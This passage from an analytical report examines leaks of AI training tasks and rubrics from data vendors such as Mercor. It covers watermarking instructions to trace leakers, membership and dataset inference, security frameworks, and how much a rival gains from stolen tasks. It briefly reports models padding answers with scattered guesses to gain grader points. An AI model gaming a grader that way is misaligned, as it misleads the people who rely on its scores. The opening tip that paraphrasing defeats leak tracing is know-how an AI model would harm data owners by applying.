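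A single leaker can defeat this kind of tracing by paraphrasing. If a contractor asks a chatbot to rewrite the manual, every "for example" may disappear. Differences in content, such as the name of an invented company in an illustration, are more likely to survive. But the vendor can't vary the scoring rules, which matter most, because two lawyers following different rules would produce inconsistent data. Leaking only a short extract also protects the leaker. If a photographed page contains five of the fifteen places where the wording varies, the vendor can only narrow 30,000 readers down to about 940.

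Vendors don't appear to have said publicly whether they mark their instructions this way, which is unsurprising because the method works best on people who don't know about it.

### Detecting stolen tasks in a rival's model

A rival that trains on stolen tasks has no reason to publish them, so the laboratory may have only the finished model to examine. Researchers have used a technique called membership inference to try to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data, usually by checking whether the model assigns the text a higher probability than similar ones. It works poorly on single texts. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested several methods on open models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most did little better than guessing.

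A whole dataset gives more evidence of training than a single text. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini and colleagues (2024) combined many weak signals across each collection of texts to distinguish those a model had been trained on from those it had not. Their method needs a comparison set from the same source that the model definitely wasn't trained on. A laboratory could create one by withholding a random tenth of its rubrics from all vendors.

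Even a clear difference may not convince a court, because nobody outside the rival can train the same model without the disputed data to see how it would have behaved. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection and recommends choosing the marker at random beforehand. For example, a laboratory could draw a fictional company's name from a list of 1,000 and use it in its tasks. If the rival's model had not been trained on those tasks, there would be a one in 1,000 chance of it assigning that name the highest probability of appearing in the task.

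These methods were designed mainly for models that learn to reproduce text. In reinforcement learning, the model reads the prompt but doesn't learn to repeat it, and normally never sees the rubric. A canary string in a rubric would therefore leave no trace in the model, though one in a golden output might if the rival trained its model to imitate that output.

Tao and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*. Existing detection methods performed close to chance. They did better by asking a model to solve a problem again in a different way, since a model that has practised on the problem tends to repeat the same line of reasoning. Their test requires the model's probabilities for possible next words, which companies often don't reveal for commercial models. Even a positive result would show only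 that the rival had used the task. To find out who supplied it, the laboratory would still need a marker that differed by vendor or reader.

### Security standards written for model weights

Published security standards for AI laboratories deal mostly with model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Much of this work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organization RAND. The report identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. It advises laboratories to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, give fewer people access and set up a programme against insider threats.

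The last piece of advice suits training tasks well enough, but the others don't. Very few people need to handle a model's weights directly, but thousands have to read the tasks. Weights are also very large. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. If a limit allowed one gigabyte a day, a thief would need almost three years to remove a terabyte of weights. Under the same limit, the thief could take 50,000 tasks of ten kilobytes each in half a day.

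Later frameworks have kept the focus on model weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its May 2025 version, called for protecting the weights of its more dangerous models against corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 uses RAND's levels to specify how well the company should protect weights. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft by people inside or outside the company, and doesn't mention rubrics or data vendors. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, calls for background checks on contractors who could gain access to unreleased weights, so a lawyer who writes tasks in a browser at home wouldn't be covered.

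This emphasis is reasonable because these documents are meant to prevent catastrophes, and a stolen model can do far more damage than a stolen rubric. But a laboratory that follows the documents closely may still have no rule about who can open its rubrics.

Official guidance on training data deals mainly with the risk that outside suppliers will deliver corrupted data, and less with what they might learn. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, its partner agencies and several allied governments published *AI Data Security*, which recommends encrypting training data, classifying it by sensitivity, restricting access and using digital signatures to detect changes. Signatures can reveal whether someone has altered a rubric, but not whether someone has read it.

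Laboratories set most of their requirements for vendors in contracts, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's supplier terms. To check compliance, a laboratory needs the vendor's access logs and its list of who can read the project material, or it has to run the project on its own platform. OpenAI can run projects on its Feather platform, where it can close an account without waiting for a vendor, but it still can't see whether a contractor is recording the screen with a phone.

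## How much a rival gains from what contractors carry

How much a leaked rubric harms a laboratory depends on how much it improves a competitor's model. Mercor's own training experiments are the best public evidence that expert tasks can improve a model a great deal, but they used whole datasets, and a single contractor carries far less.

### What 1,800 tasks did for an open model

Foody's figures for corporate law, a rise from 4.7% to 26.6%, come from a model that Mercor described in February. Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* that Applied Compute, which builds AI agents for businesses, trained GLM 4.7 on almost 2,000 of Mercor's tasks. The score is pass@1 on the public test that Vidgen and colleagues described, which has 160 law tasks. The model solved seven or eight of them in an average run before this training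 and about 43 after it. The rise of 22 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, which could explain a difference of perhaps eight points with that many tasks.

Mercor kept the test tasks out of the training. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026), in *Expert data drives model performance*, state that none of the 874 tasks in a first training run, and none of the simulated workplaces they used, appeared in the test. Mercor says the same of the larger set. But the training and test tasks have the same format, cover the same three professions and come from the same vendor, so part of what the model learned may be how Mercor's experts ask questions and write criteria.

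Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, tested whether the trained model also improved on other tasks. It scored 8 points higher on a test of using 604 software tools and 7.7 points higher on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, although Robinson ran GDPval only once. It also improved in medicine, which wasn't in the training tasks, because it dropped fewer details from its answers. At least some of what it learned therefore carried over to other kinds of work.

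The before-and-after comparison has two weaknesses. First, Mercor tested the original and trained models in different harnesses, the software through which a model reads files and uses tools. Foody and colleagues note that the original model's harness often raises scores, so switching harnesses may have hidden some of the improvement, but the published figures don't separate the effect of the harness from that of the training. Second, the trained model's final answers were three times as long. Foody and colleagues saw no sign that it was scattering guesses to pick up points. Five months later, however, Mercor found other models doing this, and *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports penalties of over 20% for some older models under a stricter grader. The February score predates that grader.

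A later experiment, reported in Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), is easier to check. The score of Qwen3.5-397B, a larger open model, rose from 16.11% to 27.29% across all three professions after training on 1,928 tasks. Most of the improvement remained when Mercor switched to a very different harness. Mercor published the training script, the finished model and the records of its test attempts, so outsiders can verify the score, though they need the tasks to repeat the training.

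A gain of about 11 points from a dataset of this size is believable, even though Mercor has an interest in a good result. A rival that obtained such a dataset could expect real progress in the professions it covers, provided its model started from a similar level.

### What the hackers' asking price shows

Kannegieter argues in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the data stolen from Mercor in March could be a bargain for a competitor. The reported asking price for a non-exclusive copy was $1 million, less than the $1.5 million or more that Mercor was paying its contractors each day.

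The pay figure is plausible. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子. About two-thirds of that went to contractors, or about $2.3 million a day, so the price would equal less than 11 hours of their combined pay.

But Mercor's spending on its data doesn't show how much the stolen copy would be worth to anyone else. A buyer couldn't easily inspect the files first, would risk a lawsuit or prosecution, and might find that competitors had bought them too. Most of the data by volume was interview videos and identity documents, according to the hackers' reported breakdown. Kannegieter concedes that it is unclear how much training data or information about secret procedures leaked. The low price could mean that the sellers were offering billions of dollars' worth of work cheaply, that they had little of it, or that they hoped to sell the same copy many times.

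### How little one person carries

The 256 experts who worked on the public test produced 480 tasks, an average of fewer than two each, though they also built the simulated workplaces and reviewed one another's work. Rubric writers on other projects can produce more. The linguist in Dzieza's feature wrote three or four rubrics a week before the model caught up with him. At that rate, he would write up to 200 in a 50-week year.

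Mercor's September result allows a rough estimate of how much those tasks would help a rival. If all 1,928 tasks contributed equally to the gain of 11.2 points, two tasks would add about 0.01 points and 200 would add about 1.2. Tasks probably don't contribute equally, but these figures show the rough scale. Mercor advises treating differences of about a point as ties, even after averaging three runs of the test, so a rival that trained on everything the linguist wrote in a year might not be able to tell whether the tasks had helped.

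Ten people with 200 tasks each would have a dataset as large as Mercor's, if their tasks didn't overlap. They would still need the workplaces, each of which Mercor delivers as a single file containing the documents and the software for working with them. If a lawyer copies only her prompts and rubrics, a rival can't use them to train a model to find a date in an email, because it doesn't have the email. The rival would have to rebuild the mailbox around her question, which is a large part of the original work.

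Even the complete set of 1,928 tasks is small for a major laboratory. A laboratory that buys 50,000 tasks a month buys that many in a little over a day. The same folder could be a big addition for a start-up that has bought only a few thousand.

The value of what contractors carry also depends on how good the rival's model already is. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* puts the three best models at 66% to 68% in corporate law. Mercor ranks models mainly by the share of criteria they meet, and the trained GLM 4.7 reached 54.8% on that measure in February. The leaders would probably gain less from those 1,800 tasks than GLM 4.7 did, but a laboratory whose model is a year behind could still gain a lot.

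That laboratory also has the cheapest alternatives to stolen tasks. Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that a model weaker than Kimi K3, a recent Chinese open model, can learn from tasks that K3 writes. So the laboratories that could learn most from old tasks have the least need to steal them. The leading laboratories need new tasks about failures that current models still make.

### Tasks, methods and priorities

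Besides obtaining stolen tasks, a rival could learn methods for making and scoring tasks, or find out what another laboratory is trying to improve. A contractor can convey both in a short conversation.

Mercor's September experiment shows how much a few practical methods can help. Before training, its engineers read through a smaller model's failed attempts and found faults in the harness. Some Python packages were missing, the PowerPoint tool returned nothing even when it had worked, and the PDF reader scrambled tables with several columns. Fixing these and similar problems, which an engineer could explain in ten minutes, raised the untrained model's average score from 22.74% to 28.69%. Mercor estimates that a full pass of training on the unfixed harness would have produced about the same gain.

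Scoring can have similar hidden problems. On file-editing tasks, Mercor's grader compared the file before and after the edit, and the model struggled to learn. A better tool for comparing files solved the problem. A rival that didn't know this might spend weeks looking for the fault in the tasks or the model.

A rival can also gain from knowing what failed. Mercor tried several ways of penalizing overlong attempts, and none helped. A competitor that knows this can spend its computing budget on something else, although a method that fails for one model may work for another.

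These examples probably overstate what a rival would learn from a typical contractor. Rubric writers don't repair PDF readers, and a rival's software has different faults from Mercor's. Mercor has already published the more general advice, to read failed attempts before paying for training. Its best single change to the training algorithm added 3.9 points, but contractors normally don't see that part of a laboratory's work.

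A blogger named ajing argues that a stolen rubric may also leave out what its writers learned from earlier versions. But the same post, which relies on unconfirmed reports about the Mercor theft, describes more than a dozen dated copies of one rubric, which a thief could compare.

Knowing a laboratory's priorities helps a rival mainly by giving it a head start. Suppose a laboratory is six months from releasing a model that handles long email threads well, and a rival needs four months to build its own training tasks for that skill. If the rival hears about the plan today, it can have the tasks in four months, rather than the ten it would take if it waited for the release. The leak saves it six months, unless it was already working on the same skill.

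What a contractor knows about a developer's priorities will often be of little use to a rival, because many priorities are easy to guess. Foody said publicly that models need more training in working with other people. He estimated that most people say 60% or 70% of their tasks at work involve others, while only about 1% of tests measure this. A competitor could act on that without an informant. It would gain more from learning, for example, that an unreleased model fails at a particular kind of medical judgement and that its developer has just ordered 5,000 tasks to fix it.

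The table summarizes who could supply each kind of gain. The entries are inferences from the roles and projects described in earlier sections.

| What the rival gains | From one contractor | From a group of contractors | From a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A few, or perhaps 200 from a productive year, often without the files they need | A usable dataset, if the members cover the same field and can get the files | Complete packages from several laboratories, except those that laboratories keep on their own platforms |
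| Methods | The rules and tricks of one role; more from an engineer or reviewer | Most of the process for making tasks, including how the instructions changed | A tested process for every stage, but usually not the laboratory's training algorithm |
| Priorities | The subject of one project, sometimes with a good guess at the client | A rough outline of one laboratory's orders | Quantities, deadlines and changes of direction for several laboratories |

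What a single contractor remembers may be worth more to a rival than the tasks she can copy. A vendor can lose all three kinds at once.

### What a rival could get without a leak

A rival's gain from leaked tasks is the increase in its model's score from training on them, minus the increase it would have achieved anyway with tasks it could buy or make.

Buying the 1,800 tasks wouldn't be very expensive. Foody gave $2,000 as an example price for a custom law task, which comes to $3.6 million for 1,800. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive tasks cost four to five times as much as tasks the vendor also sells to others. If Foody's price includes exclusivity, shared tasks of the same kind might cost $720,000 to $900,000 in total. A laboratory that stole the tasks would therefore save between $0.7 million and $3.6 million and take on the legal risk.

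A rival that stole the tasks would still have to pay for training. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a firm that builds environments, of about $2,400 in computing per task, or $4.3 million for 1,800 tasks. Foody's $500,000 works out to about $280 a task, so the cost varies widely. On the higher estimate, computing costs more than the tasks do. A rival could waste that money if the stolen tasks have broken graders, whereas a legitimate customer can ask the vendor to fix them.

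Mercor offers licences for more than 50,000 ready-made tasks in over 30 fields, with samples available the same day. Chinese laboratories, which American commentators often name as the likeliest thieves, already buy from American vendors. Forbes put spending by the six largest at about $500 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). That figure is rough, because Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs who said they had it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives a similar total and identifies at least nine American companies that help Chinese laboratories develop models.

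Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) puts Chinese customers at about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter, which would be at least $6 million. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year to win more clients, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, have criticized these sales, and Foody has denied that Mercor helps anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models (Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*).

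Laboratories that buy ready-made datasets also get some of the methods used to make them. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* says such datasets let Chinese laboratories acquire techniques that vendors perfected while working for the leading American ones, and skip months of testing. A laboratory that has bought thousands of good rubrics can study how they are written. A contractor who then explains how to write them adds less than she would have before the purchase.

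Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, an American advocacy group, wants the US government to restrict sales of the tasks to Chinese laboratories. In a report summarized by Townhall, the group complains that "what once had to be stolen can increasingly be purchased". If Chinese laboratories could no longer buy the tasks, leaked copies would become more valuable to them, and they would have more reason to approach contractors.

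Rivals can also hire a laboratory's researchers, read published work such as Mercor's training guide, or train on the answers of a competitor's model. Unlike a contractor, a researcher who has run the training usually knows which tasks improved the model. Kannegieter notes that Anthropic has accused Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek of training on its models' answers on a large scale.

None of these lawful sources reliably provides a current list of an unreleased model's errors or the exact instructions a laboratory wrote to fix them. A rival therefore gains most from a leak of recent, exclusive material about one laboratory's model, and little from a leak of a well-made accounting task that resembles thousands already on sale.

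### What would show that a leak helped

No public evidence shows that any laboratory has improved a model with material leaked by contractors or stolen from a vendor. The nearest claim is about environments bought from Surge AI, which the research firm SemiAnalysis believes played a major role in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, according to EconoTimes. Both models were available before the theft from Mercor. If a Chinese model improves sharply after March 2026, the timing alone can't show whether its developer used stolen tasks or bought more tasks.

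A sudden jump in scores on Mercor's test wouldn't prove theft either. All 480 original tasks, with their rubrics and answers, have been public since January, so anyone could have trained a model on them.

To prove that a rival gained from leaked material, someone would have to show that the rival used it in training and that it made a difference. A marker planted in one vendor's copy could show that the rival used it, as could internal messages that come out in a lawsuit. Showing that it made a difference is harder because there is no otherwise identical model trained without the material for comparison.

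A laboratory that knows what it lost could still estimate the effect with an experiment. It could train one copy of an open model on the leaked tasks and another on the same number of tasks that anyone can buy, using the same amount of computing, and then test both on new tasks. If the first copy gained 11 points and the second gained 10, the leak would be worth about one point to a rival with a similar model. Mercor's experiments compare a trained model only with an untrained one, so they show that the tasks work but not how much better they are than tasks anyone can buy.

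A similar experiment could measure the value of leaked methods. The laboratory could give two teams the same budget to build tasks, give only one of them the leaked instructions, and compare the models trained on their work. Dates would probably be the best evidence of whether a competitor gained from learning the laboratory's priorities. If a competitor began recruiting hundreds of radiologists shortly after a leak about a secret radiology project, and months before the resulting model came out, the leak would be a likely explanation. However, the competitor could also have noticed the laboratory's advertisements for radiologists.
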